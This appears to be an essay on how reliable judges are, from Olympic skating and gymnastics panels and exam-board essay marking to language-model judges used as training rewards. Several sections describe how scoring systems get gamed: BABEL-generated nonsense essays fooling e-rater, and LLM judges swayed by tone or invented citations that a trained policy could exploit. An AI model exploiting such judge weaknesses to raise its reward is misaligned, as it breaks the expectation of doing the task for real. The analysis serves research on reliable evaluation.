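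The ice dance event at the 2026 Winter Olympics in Milan revived the argument. Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France scored 225.82 and beat Madison Chock and Evan Bates of the United States by 1.43 points, according to The Express Tribune (2026). The French judge, Jezabel Dabouis, had put the French couple nearly eight points ahead in the free dance. Newsday (2026) reported that the Americans would have won without Dabouis's scores. The union said that some variation in scores was normal, that it had mechanisms to reduce the effect, and that it had full confidence in the marks.

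The scores alone don't show whether this was bias. A judge who honestly thought the French couple much better would have given the same marks, and in a contest this close, different marks from any one judge could have changed the result. But the case shows a limit of trimming. The computer trims the marks for each element and each broader quality separately, so a judge who stays within the range of the other marks on most items loses few marks to trimming and can still build up a large difference over the whole programme. Because the union had ended anonymity, outsiders could at least see which judge had given the marks.

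### How gymnastics measures a judge's error

Gymnastics judges mark execution out of 10, deducting points for faults listed in a rulebook, the Code of Points. Since 2006, the International Gymnastics Federation (FIG) has worked on a program to evaluate judges. Mercier and Heiniger (2018), in *Judging the Judges*, rebuilt the program's statistics using about 118,000 marks from 21 international and continental competitions held between 2013 and 2016.

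Measuring a judge's error requires an estimate of the score the routine deserved, which the FIG calls a control score. The FIG sometimes produces one by reviewing video after a competition, but not every routine had a reliable one. Mercier and Heiniger therefore used the median of all the marks available for a routine, including any from reviewers. They defined a judge's error as the judge's mark minus this median.

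The typical size of the error depended strongly on the quality of the routine. Judges agreed closely on the best routines and much less on poor ones. The difference was regular enough for Mercier and Heiniger to fit a curve for the typical error (the standard deviation of judges' errors) at each control score. They fitted separate curves for each apparatus, because some are harder to judge. The pommel horse, for example, produces larger errors than the vault. A judge's result for one routine is then:

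marking score = (judge's mark − control score) / typical error at that control score

Suppose the typical error is 0.4 for a routine worth 7.0 and 0.1 for one worth 9.5, and a judge scores both 0.2 too high. The marking scores are 0.5 and 2.0, so the second error counts as four times as large. To get an overall figure, the program squares the judge's marking scores, averages them and takes the square root, which gives 1.46 here. A perfect judge would get 0, and one whose errors always equal the typical error would get 1.

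Gymnastics judges were more accurate on the best routines, whereas wine judges and conference reviewers agreed more about what was bad. A likely reason is that the Code of Points has judges score execution by looking for faults, and a good routine has few faults to disagree about. But the artistry marks that Mercier and Heiniger examined showed almost the same pattern. A companion study, *Judging the Judges* (Heiniger and Mercier, 2018), modelled how errors vary with performance in eight sports, including figure skating, and found a systemic problem in dressage, where judges disagree about what a good performance is.

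Smaller judging errors on the best performances don't necessarily make it easier to pick the winner. Vault judges are accurate, but many gymnasts perform the same vaults about equally well, so even small errors can change their ranking.

### What the federation does with the results

The FIG uses the marking scores to give judges feedback, choose the best of them for the Olympics and other major events, and find suspicious marks. The program flags a mark when its error is more than twice the typical error multiplied by that judge's overall score. If the typical error is 0.2, a precise judge with an overall score of 0.5 is flagged for errors above 0.2, and an erratic judge with a score of 1.5 for errors above 0.6. The limit varies by judge because a fixed one would mostly catch erratic judges, who may be unbiased, and could miss precise judges who are dishonest. The rule flags about 5% of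 marks. A judge could avoid flags by being erratic all the time, but that would ruin the judge's overall score and chance of a good appointment.

A flag can reflect an honest mistake, or a judge who was right when the rest of the panel was wrong, so it isn't proof of cheating. Large disagreements lead to a video review after the competition, and in very rare cases to disciplinary action.

The federation stopped using another measure, which scored judges on whether they ranked gymnasts in the right order. In simulations of equally good judges, ranking scores either duplicated the marking score or penalized judges who happened to make a small mistake between two medallists. The FIG also insisted that a judge who ranks everyone correctly but is always too generous is not a good judge, because they aren't applying the Code of Points. In GRPO, such constant generosity would cancel out.

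Mercier and Heiniger also tested whether specially chosen judges deserve extra influence. In artistic gymnastics, two "reference judges" mark each routine alongside five ordinary judges. The score normally comes from the middle three of the five ordinary marks. If the reference judges agree with each other but differ enough from the panel, their average counts for half the result, which gives each of them more weight than any ordinary judge. The reference judges were no more accurate than the ordinary ones, and in some other disciplines they were worse. Outside panels and senior observers did no better. Mercier and Heiniger recommended adding such people to the panel as ordinary members, because a larger panel is more robust.

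The main weakness of the program is the control score. If most of a panel misses the same fault, the median is wrong, and the one judge who saw the fault appears to have made the error. Video review helps only if it is independent, and Mercier and Heiniger found that it sometimes wasn't. Some committees agreed on a score by talking it over, and members could be friends of the judges under review or know what marks those judges had given.

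### How skaters adapted to the rules

Even an unbiased panel can reward the wrong thing if it applies a flawed rule. The 2008 skating rules multiplied a jump's base value by 1.1 if the skater started it in the second half of the free skating programme, the longer of the two programmes. The stated purpose was "to give credit for even distribution of difficulties". Jumps are harder late in the programme because the skater is tired, so without a bonus skaters had good reason to do them early.

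But the formula rewarded late jumps, not evenly spread ones. Suppose a skater plans seven jumps worth 7 points each. Doing three in the first half and four in the second earns a bonus of 2.8 points, while doing all seven in the second half earns 4.9. Each jump moved to the second half adds 0.7 points, so the highest bonus goes to a programme as lopsided as the front-loaded ones the rule was meant to discourage.

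Skaters worked this out and moved their jumps later in their programmes, a practice known as backloading. The extra points were partly deserved, since jumping on tired legs is a real achievement, but the rule was producing programmes that officials hadn't wanted. By 2012 the union had extended the bonus to the short programme for single skaters. The union's congress didn't severely curtail backloading for bonus points until 2018, according to Hersh in *Balancing act*. The same congress limited quadruple jumps, as officials tried to restore a balance between athletic difficulty and artistry.

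Any system that adds up points for separate elements encourages this kind of adaptation. The simplest way to exploit it would be to add more elements, but the 2008 rules already ignored any beyond the permitted number. Backloading was harder to prevent because every jump was legal and the skaters were only doing what the formula rewarded. The union could repair the rule only after seeing how skaters used it, and its congress meets every two years. The late-jump bonus was in place for at least ten years before it was restricted.

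Better measurement wouldn't have shortened that delay. Skating judges already had touch screens with video replay under the 2008 rules, and ISU (2024) said AI and other computer assistance might make judging quicker, fairer and more transparent. Such tools might detect an incomplete rotation that a judge would miss, but they would not have stopped backloading. Applying the late-jump bonus required only a clock and a multiplication, which a computer could do without error.

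## What exam boards require of markers and scoring machines

In 2012 more than 655,000 people took the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate schools, and each wrote two essays, according to the test's owner, the Educational Testing Service (ETS). The number of essays is a strong reason to mark them by machine, but a testing organisation must decide how accurate a machine has to be before its scores can affect candidates.

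### Four numerical conditions

Three ETS researchers, Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), set out the best-known guidelines for using machine scores alongside human ones on high-stakes tests in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. They wanted evidence that the machine measures what the test is for, that its scores relate sensibly to other measures of the same ability, and that it works across different tasks. Their numerical limits on how far the machine may differ from human markers are the part that other organisations adopted most widely.

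The main limit uses quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for scores that have an order. *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) gives the formula, which amounts to:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the two scores / average squared difference expected by chance)

The chance figure is what you would get by pairing each human score with the machine's score for a randomly chosen essay. The formula weights disagreements by the square of their size, as Krippendorff's alpha does on a numerical scale.

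Suppose markers score essays from 1 to 6, and every marker's and machine's scores have a variance of 1 and nearly the same mean. Pairing their scores at random would give an average squared difference of about 2. Two markers agree exactly on 60 of 100 essays, differ by one point on 38 and by two points on 2. Their average squared difference is (38 × 1 + 2 × 4) / 100 = 0.46, so their weighted kappa is 1 − 0.46/2 = 0.77. A machine agrees exactly with the first marker on 55 essays, differs by one point on 42 and by two points on 3. The average squared difference is then 0.54, and the weighted kappa is 0.73.

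The table applies the limits to this machine (A) and to another (B) with the same kappa. Mean differences are in standard deviations of the human scores. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues, 2026) and ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) attribute these limits to the framework. ETS mentions both 0.10 and 0.15 as common limits for subgroups, and the table uses 0.10, the stricter of the two.

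| Condition | Limit | Machine A | Machine B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted kappa with a human marker | at least 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Drop from human–human kappa (0.77) | less than 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Difference in mean score, all candidates | less than 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Largest difference in mean score, any subgroup | less than 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Result | | pass | fail |

Machine B gives one fifth of the candidates, say those writing in a second language, 0.20 points more than human markers do, and scores everyone else correctly. This adds 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008 to the average squared difference, which lowers kappa by 0.004. A systematic error can therefore have almost no effect on an overall agreement figure. The subgroup check finds the error only if someone has defined that subgroup.

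*Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* (2025) lists four subgroup checks in the framework, one of which is comparing means. The other three compare groups on how closely machine and human scores are related, how reliable the machine is, and how well its scores predict an outside measure. For a judge that supplies a reward, the useful groups would be kinds of answer, such as long and short ones or confident and hesitant ones.

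### Why human agreement is the benchmark

At a kappa or correlation of 0.70, the machine accounts for about half of the variance in human scores, since 0.7 squared is 0.49. In *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) give this as the reason for the 0.70 minimum. Testing organisations also often require 0.70 between human markers. The limit on how far the machine's agreement with humans may fall below agreement between humans matters when humans agree unusually well. If two markers agree at 0.90, a machine at 0.75 clears the minimum but is clearly worse than the marker it would replace.

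Matching human agreement is easier than it sounds, because human scores contain random error. ETS gives the relation:

correlation of machine with human = correlation of machine with true score × √(human reliability)

The true score here is the average score that trained markers would give the essay. Suppose two human markers correlate at 0.64, so that each correlates with the true score at 0.80. A machine that correlates with the true score at 0.85 will correlate with a human marker at 0.68, so it agrees with the humans more than they agree with each other. Yet 28% of the variance in its scores is still error. If the machine always gives the same essay the same score, none of that error is noise. ETS similarly expects human markers' errors to be unrelated to other variables, but says a machine's errors may not be.

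The limits stop working when human markers agree poorly. If two markers correlate at only 0.40, even a machine that predicts true scores perfectly will correlate with one marker at 0.63 and miss the 0.70 minimum. Yet a machine at 0.31 would meet the limit on the drop. ETS found that when human markers' weighted kappa is below 0.60, machines built to predict their scores are nearly always too inaccurate to use. Single NeurIPS reviewers had a reliability of about 0.30 or less, a level that ETS says casts doubt on whether markers can apply the scoring guide at all.

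ETS therefore prefers to compare the machine with the true score, using the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE):

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error in predicting the true score / variance of the true scores)

Nobody can observe a true score, but a sample of essays with two human scores each is enough to estimate how much of the machine's apparent error comes from errors in the human scores. ETS suggests a minimum PRMSE of 0.70, and 0.95 if the machine is to be interchangeable with a human. Between those values, it asks for a higher PRMSE when the stakes are high, when the machine determines more of the final result, and when there is little other evidence that the machine measures the right thing. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test question on which the machine would have easily passed the usual checks, with a weighted kappa of 0.86 and a mean difference of 0.01, but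 had a PRMSE of only 0.25.

PRMSE removes random human error but not shared error, because the true score here is itself an average of human scores.

### How boards check human markers

Before marking begins, senior examiners choose some candidates' answers and agree a definitive mark for each. The marking system inserts these answers, called seeds, into each marker's queue, and the marker scores them without knowing which they are. Seeds typically make up about 5% of the queue, according to *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) by Ofqual, England's exams regulator. ETS describes one programme that gave experienced markers a seed about once every 20 answers, and another that gave occasional markers one every 10.

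Hodgson served judges the same wine more than once, which could reveal only a judge's noise. A seed has an agreed mark to compare against, so it can also reveal leniency and, over enough seeds, taste. It can't reveal an error that the senior examiners share. Seeds may also make markers look more accurate than they are. One ETS programme reviewed every seed on which fewer than 60% of scores matched the agreed score, and stopped using some that were on the border between two scores. The remaining seeds were probably easier to mark than ordinary answers.

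The same programme had a second marker score a random 5% of answers. Weighted kappa was usually 0.73 to 0.83 between markers and 0.78 to 0.85 with the seeds. Boards can also use double marking to correct individual scores. If two scores differ by more than a set amount, an experienced third marker looks at the answer. This works well against occasional mistakes, but if both markers make the same mistake, their scores match and the third marker never sees the answer.

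Markers can also become harsher or more generous over time. To detect this, ETS staff in one programme mixed 2,000 answers from the previous three years with new ones, without telling the markers which were old. If answers that had originally received a 2 now averaged more than 2.25 or less than 1.75, staff investigated. Markers who fall below the required accuracy have to retrain or stop marking, and the board may replace the scores they have already given.

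ETS also warns that candidates' answers can change over time and make old seeds obsolete. This happens slowly in an exam, but in reinforcement learning the policy's answers change with every update, so a judge can become less accurate even if the judge itself stays the same. Seeds collected before training would not reveal the drop in accuracy.

### How often candidates get the definitive grade

Ofqual used seeds to estimate how often ordinary marking leads to the same grade as the definitive marks. For a single exam paper, the probability was just over 50% in English literature, about 85% in physics and about 95% in French, according to Tes' *Markers disagree with ‘correct’ grades on half of English literature exam papers*. Dickens, in *Half of English Literature exam papers not given ‘correct’ grade, Ofqual finds*, notes that these figures reflect test design as well as inconsistent marking.

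The width of the grades is one design choice that affects how many candidates get the definitive grade. Suppose marking errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 marks, and candidates are spread evenly across each grade. If each grade covers 10 marks, about 76% of candidates will get the definitive grade. If each covers 5 marks, only about 55% will, even though the marking is equally accurate. Pass/fail rewards have the same problem when many answers are close to the pass mark.

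According to Tes's report on Ofqual's 2018 update, candidates in every qualification studied had a better than 95% chance of being within one grade of the definitive grade, and consistency had been stable from 2013 to 2017. HEPI's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?* takes a harsher view of the same update. "Wrong" here means different from the grade a senior examiner's mark would produce, and a second senior examiner might not always give that mark either. Appeals can correct only some of these errors, because schools and candidates challenge few grades (4.6% in 2025; Tes, 2025) and a candidate whose grade is too high has no reason to appeal.

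### Essays written for the machine

ETS's scoring program, e-rater, measures features of an essay, such as vocabulary, rate of grammatical errors and organisation, and combines them to predict the score a human marker would give. It does this very well on ordinary essays. ETS cites a 2010 evaluation in which e-rater agreed with a human marker more closely than two human markers agreed with each other, on one task from the GRE and one from the TOEFL, a test of English.

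By then ETS knew that e-rater behaved differently when people tried to fool it. For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) told writing experts in detail how the program worked and invited them to write essays that it would score too high or too low. Two trained human readers scored the same essays for comparison. The writers were more successful at getting scores that were too high than too low. Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater might fail if it were the only scorer on a high-stakes test. ETS added flags to later versions to identify such essays, according to Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014).

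Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then automated the attack. His BABEL Generator produces incoherent essays that contain the features scoring programs reward. He describes it in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* as a demonstration that students could get a high score from any of several programs by putting such features into any paper, however incoherent. On his *BABEL Generator* website, he says its essays consistently got high scores from every program he tried, including e-rater and its commercial rival IntelliMetric.

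ETS responded with a filter. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes this kind of defence as an iterative process in which developers evaluate each new strategy that comes to light and look for a countermeasure. In December 2023, ETS received a patent on a classifier that learns to separate generated nonsense from essays written in good faith.

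Perelman objects that the filter solves a problem that doesn't exist, because no student can run the BABEL generator during an exam. He worries instead that students can put the same features into their own essays, which a filter that recognises BABEL's output may not catch. His first point is convincing for an exam hall, but it fails for reinforcement learning, where the candidate is itself a text generator and can produce anything that scores well.

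High agreement with human markers on ordinary essays had not predicted how e-rater would score essays written to exploit it. Ordinary candidates who write well also tend to use a wide vocabulary and make few grammatical errors, so these features are good evidence of quality until someone uses them just to raise the score. A validation sample will contain too few such essays to affect the result much. Suppose a machine has a weighted kappa of 0.80 because the average squared difference between its scores and a human marker's is 0.4, compared with 2 expected by chance. If it also overrates one essay in a thousand by four points, its kappa falls only to about 0.79. But if the machine's scores are used as a training reward, the AI being trained could learn to write every essay like the overrated one.

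On the GRE and TOEFL, ETS combines e-rater's scores with human ones, so a candidate who fooled the program would still have to convince a human marker. When a policy's reward comes only from a machine judge, no human checks the scores.

### Language models as scorers

Researchers now apply the same measures to language models. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) still treats a weighted kappa above 0.70 as acceptable and one above 0.80 as strong. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis, pools 890 weighted kappas from studies in which language models scored children's short answers to the same ten questions, and accounts for how much human markers agreed on those questions.

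The twelve language models in Sunkavalli's study of Brazilian essays had correlations with human marks of at most 0.56. A weighted kappa can't exceed the correlation, so none of them could have reached the 0.70 minimum.

Wilkens and colleagues criticise reporting weighted kappa alone. They compared eight kinds of scoring model on 27,000 essays from a French language exam, each with two human scores. They also used a separate set of 961 essays, which is a much better benchmark because each essay has at least nine human scores. Besides agreement, they tested whether the models were fair to different groups of candidates and whether it was possible to tell when a model's score was likely to be wrong.

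A model can also have a low kappa and still match the level of agreement between human markers. In *Toward Subtrait-Level Model Explainability in Automated Writing Evaluation* (2025), a language model scored ten narrow aspects of student writing, with weighted kappas of only 0.2 to 0.4. On several aspects of how students used evidence, this was similar to the agreement between two human markers. The model was fairly consistent, varying by less than 0.3 of a point between runs, but it was bad at recognising the best and worst work. On seven of the ten aspects, it correctly scored no more than 10% of the responses at one or more score levels. If a model like this supplied the reward, weakness at the top of the scale would be especially harmful, because the policy would often get no extra credit for its best answers.

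## How consistent and accurate AI judges are before training begins

Hodgson tested wine judges by serving them the same wine three times. The same test is much easier to run on an AI judge. A language model keeps no memory of earlier calls, so researchers don't need to disguise the repeats, and they can repeat thousands of judgments cheaply.

### Judging the same item again

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) had each of three open models judge the same items three times with the same prompt and settings. For SummaC, the judge decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its source article. For MT-Bench, it compared two chatbots' conversations with a user and picked the better one or declared a tie. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs.

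| | Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Qwen3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SummaC | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| MT-Bench | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

Only Qwen3 on SummaC came close to an alpha of 0.8, the usual threshold for good agreement. On MT-Bench, even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for 61.3% of the conversations. Alpha between human raters on MT-Bench was also low, at 0.48, though that figure includes differences in taste as well as noise.

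Newer judges are much more consistent. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave five 2026 language models the same 972 comparisons twice. The models repeated 97% to almost 100% of their verdicts on mathematics and science questions, and 91% to 98% on a broader mix of user requests. Part of the improvement comes from an easier test, since two verdicts are more likely to match than three.

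An average can also hide questions on which the judge is close to guessing. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, had a flip rate of 0% on some questions and 46% on one about coding. Judges are probably close to guessing more often within a training group than on a mixed test set.

Much of the remaining noise comes from the sampling temperature, which the developer controls. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis of the essay audit before collecting any data, and ran the twelve models at a temperature of 0.7. Nine of them reached a reliability of 0.80 with one reading per essay, and the other three needed two. Based on comparison runs at temperature zero, the temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated readings, depending on the model.

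Haldar and Hockenmaier offer thin evidence for their warning that switching off sampling lowers accuracy. On SummaC, accuracy without sampling was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points below the average for a single sampled run, which is no more than the typical difference between runs. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

A developer can make a machine judge almost perfectly consistent, whereas only about a tenth of the State Fair's wine judges scored three glasses of the same wine within one medal group. Noise is a large part of human experts' error, but most of the error that remains in a well-configured machine judge is the same every time.

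### What repetition leaves in place

Averaging repeated scores reduces a judge's noise but not its bias, or as Sunkavalli puts it, "replication sharpens a biased estimate". The harshest of the twelve models scored essays an average of 189 points below the human reference. If its noise was typical of the audit, with a standard deviation of about 43 points, one reading of an essay with the average bias would usually be between 146 and 232 points too low. The mean of 100 readings would be ten times as precise but would still usually be between 185 and 193 points too low.

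Scoring within a GRPO group cancels a judge's harshness but not its taste. In Sunkavalli's data, taste has a variance of 3,471 and noise has a variance of 1,877, so taste makes up 65% of their combined variance with a single reading. Averaging eight readings cuts the noise variance to 235 but leaves taste unchanged, which lowers the combined variance from 5,348 to 3,706 and raises taste's share to 94%. More readings can't bring the combined variance below 3,471.

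Trained people differ less in harshness than the models do. On four sets of English essays, each scored by two trained raters, the raters' average scores differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the gap between the harshest and most lenient model was 15% to 33%. Part of the difference arises because Sunkavalli compared eleven models with only two people, but after allowing for this, the models' harshness still varied 8 to 15 times as much.

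These errors stay the same only as long as the model does. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points, and agreement with the human marks also shifted clearly in four of five such version changes. If a developer relies on a hosted judge, the reward could change in the middle of a training run.

Sunkavalli also corrected for each model's average harshness, using 100 essays that people had marked. The typical error on other essays fell from 191 points to 160, so most of the error was not a constant offset. Some of it must come from errors in the human marks, since each essay was marked only once.

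One judge can be more consistent than another but less accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 answers three times each and compared their scores with the average of nine human ratings.

| | Llama 3 (8B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same score in all three readings | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with human average | 0.28 | 0.34 |
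| Average overscoring, out of 100 | 23.0 | 9.5 |

Noise in the human ratings can't explain the low correlations, because the nine raters agreed with one another almost perfectly (an average correlation of 0.97). But both judges are small and dated, and the answers came from a version of GPT-2, a very weak model. The figures show how much a judge's consistency and accuracy can differ, but they are weak evidence of how accurate current judges are.

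### Small changes in wording

A judge's verdict may also depend on how its instructions are worded, which a repeat test can't measure because it keeps the instructions the same. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured this for 25 judges on 880 items. Each judge received every item twice under each of two instructions that differed only in wording, such as asking whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate". The effect of rewording is the judge's agreement with itself under the same wording minus its agreement across the two wordings.

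Among judges that repeated at least 90% of their verdicts, rewording lowered agreement by 18 percentage points when the task was to rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. It lowered agreement by 6 points when they judged whether a statement was true, 5 when they chose the better of two responses, and 3 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. Coherence remained the least stable task when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced its scale to two values, so the greater room for small changes on a five-point scale doesn't fully explain the difference.

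Llama 3 (8B) gave each summary the same coherence mark every time the instructions were the same, but only 67% of its marks matched when the wording changed. Repeating the same prompt would not reveal this sensitivity to wording. A training run normally uses one wording throughout, so the effect of that wording becomes part of the judge's fixed error.

Judges that check whether text is safe can also change their verdicts when a rubric is reworded but keeps the same meaning. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found a clear effect in three judges, for which rewording changed 3.5% to 7.6% of verdicts beyond the changes seen when the same rubric was repeated. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after a rewrite, but it also changed 6.8% with the original rubric, so most of its apparent sensitivity was noise.

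Small changes to the judged text can also change the verdict. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on 3,822 answers to questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two named employees lacked stamina. The judges decided whether each answer pointed to one of the two people or to neither. Ryu and colleagues then added typos and informal spelling and removed punctuation, at roughly the level found in real messages. This changed between 0.7% and 12.3% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of change.

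When random typos changed a judge's verdict, they were far more likely to change it from neutral to biased than the reverse, by a factor of up to 120. If such a judge were used to reward neutral answers, it would therefore also reward correct spelling.

### Order, length and tone

Older language models had a well-known tendency, when comparing two answers, to favour the one they read first, the longer one, or one they had written themselves. Lukassen and colleagues checked which of these biases remain by changing one feature of a comparison at a time. They counted only changes in the verdict beyond those that occur when the same comparison is repeated unchanged.

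The order effect has nearly disappeared in ordinary language-model judges. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 37% and 21% of verdicts for two judges from 2024, but at most 6% for the five from 2026. The length effect has reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, whereas all five newer judges penalised padding. A policy trained against the newer judges can't raise its reward by padding its answers, but it might by leaving out useful detail.

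Tone and fake citations still sway the newer judges about as much as they did the older ones. Adding an invented citation to the better answer, or rewriting that answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, often made judges choose the worse one. Some of these reactions may be reasonable, because it is sensible to distrust an invented citation and the emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear.

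Lukassen and colleagues did not test whether judges still prefer their own writing. If every answer in a group comes from the same policy, a general preference for that policy's style would mostly cancel out. The preference would still affect training if some answers sounded more like the judge than others.

Typed decision models are a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. They cost far less than ordinary judges, and six of the eight tested repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on user requests. However, they were more biased than the 2026 language models. Rewriting the better answer in emotional language cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and the order of the answers affected all eight models even though the prompt told them to ignore it. Asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities removes the order effect but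 doubles the cost.

The probabilities also reveal biases that a count of changed verdicts misses. For four of the features, including order and tone, the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts while its verdict stayed the same. Each of these shifts would change a reward based on the probability but not a leaderboard that counts wins.

### Why overall correlation is the wrong figure for a reward

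Developers often validate a judge by having it score many answers to many questions and correlating its scores with human scores. Training, however, compares the scores of answers to the same question. The table shows how much this difference can matter, using three answers to an easy question and three to a hard one.

| Question | True quality | Judge's score | Advantage in GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
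| Easy | 9 | 8 | −0.71 |
| Easy | 8 | 9 | +1.41 |
| Easy | 7 | 8 | −0.71 |
| Hard | 4 | 3 | −0.71 |
| Hard | 3 | 4 | +1.41 |
| Hard | 2 | 3 | −0.71 |

The correlation over all six answers is 0.93 because the judge correctly scores the answers to the easy question above those to the hard one. Within each question, the correlation is zero. GRPO subtracts each group's mean, which removes the difference between the questions, the part the judge scored correctly. The policy then learns to produce the middling answer and to avoid the best answer as strongly as the worst.

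*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured the gap on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For each prompt, GPT-5 scored four answers from Llama models on a scale of 0 to 100. The benchmark was a reference score stored with each answer rather than a new human rating.

GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall. Subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores lowered the correlation to 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, so the overall correlation mostly measured agreement about which prompts had good answers.

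Landesberg then used GPT-5's scores for best-of-4 selection and calculated how much of the possible gain they captured:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)

Recovery was 21.0%. GPT-5 picked the best answer for 31.6% of the prompts, compared with 25% for picking at random. The same pattern appeared with five other judges on a sample of 500 prompts.

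| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Claude Sonnet 4 has a higher overall correlation than GPT-4.1-mini but a lower one within prompts. The choice of test answers can distort the overall correlation further. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although it ranked the original four answers no better than before.

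In most of these tests, the answers came from different models or different instructions, whereas in training they all come from one policy. Landesberg ran a small pilot with four answers from a single model to each of 24 prompts. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the correlation within prompts was 0.29 and recovery was only 2.2%. The sample is too small for the exact figures to mean much. Landesberg didn't train a model on these scores, but GRPO, like the within-prompt correlation, discards each prompt's average, so a weak correlation within prompts should weaken its training signal too.

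Part of the problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. It could often tell tied answers apart when asked to compare them directly. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. But when a judge chose among four answers, comparing every pair instead of scoring each answer separately lowered recovery from 26% to 12% for GPT-4.1-mini (100 prompts) and from 80% to 69% for GPT-5 (40 prompts).

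Averaging several readings also helps by breaking ties. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had GPT-5.4 pick the best of four answers on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Averaging eight readings instead of using one raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5% and cut ties from 20.4% to 4.5%. But they counted every tie as a mistake. If they had broken ties at random, and the right answer had always been one of two tied for first, accuracy would have risen only from about 82% to 84%.

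### Equal agreement with different errors

A single agreement figure can hide which kind of mistake a pass-or-fail judge makes. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 624 claims with cited sources, many of them altered to introduce errors. People reviewed all the correct labels. One task was to decide whether the source supported the claim, which it did in 18% of cases. The table compares two of the judges, with the false positive rates and J calculated from the study's other figures.

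| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen's kappa with the correct labels | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| False positive rate | 14% | 2% |
| False negative rate | 18% | 47% |
| Youden's J | 0.68 | 0.51 |

GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.4-mini are equally good judges by kappa. Used as a reward, GPT-OSS-120B would reject almost half of the properly supported claims, while GPT-5.4-mini would accept about six times as many unsupported claims as GPT-OSS-120B.

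## What random judge error does to training

A policy can't learn to trigger random errors, but they still make the judge sometimes prefer the worse of two answers. These mistakes partly cancel out over many comparisons, and some researchers have trained models successfully with rewards that were wrong 40% of the time. Others found large performance losses at lower error rates.

### Picking the best of several answers

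Best-of-n is the easiest case to calculate. Suppose the answers to one question vary in true quality with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's score is the quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed. The judge's reliability r is the share of the score variance that comes from quality, so the scores have a standard deviation of 1/√r. Measuring scores and quality from the average answer:

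expected highest score = m(n) / √r

expected quality of an answer = r × its score

Here m(n) is the expected highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.77 for n = 16. The second line holds because a high score comes partly from quality and partly from luck, in proportion to their variances. Together the two lines give the quality of the answer that best-of-n keeps:

true gain = √r × m(n)

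With a perfect judge, the best of 16 answers is 1.77 standard deviations better than average. On the same scale, a judge with a reliability of 0.5 gives the winner a score of 2.50, but its true quality is only 1.25, so half of its lead comes from judge error. Reaching a true quality of 1.77 with this judge would take about 100 answers.

√r is also the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality, so the formula predicts that a judge will capture that share of the possible gain. Landesberg's best-of-4 tests roughly support this. The share each of the six judges captured was within about six percentage points of its correlation with true quality among answers to the same prompt. r is likewise the judge's reliability among answers to the same prompt.

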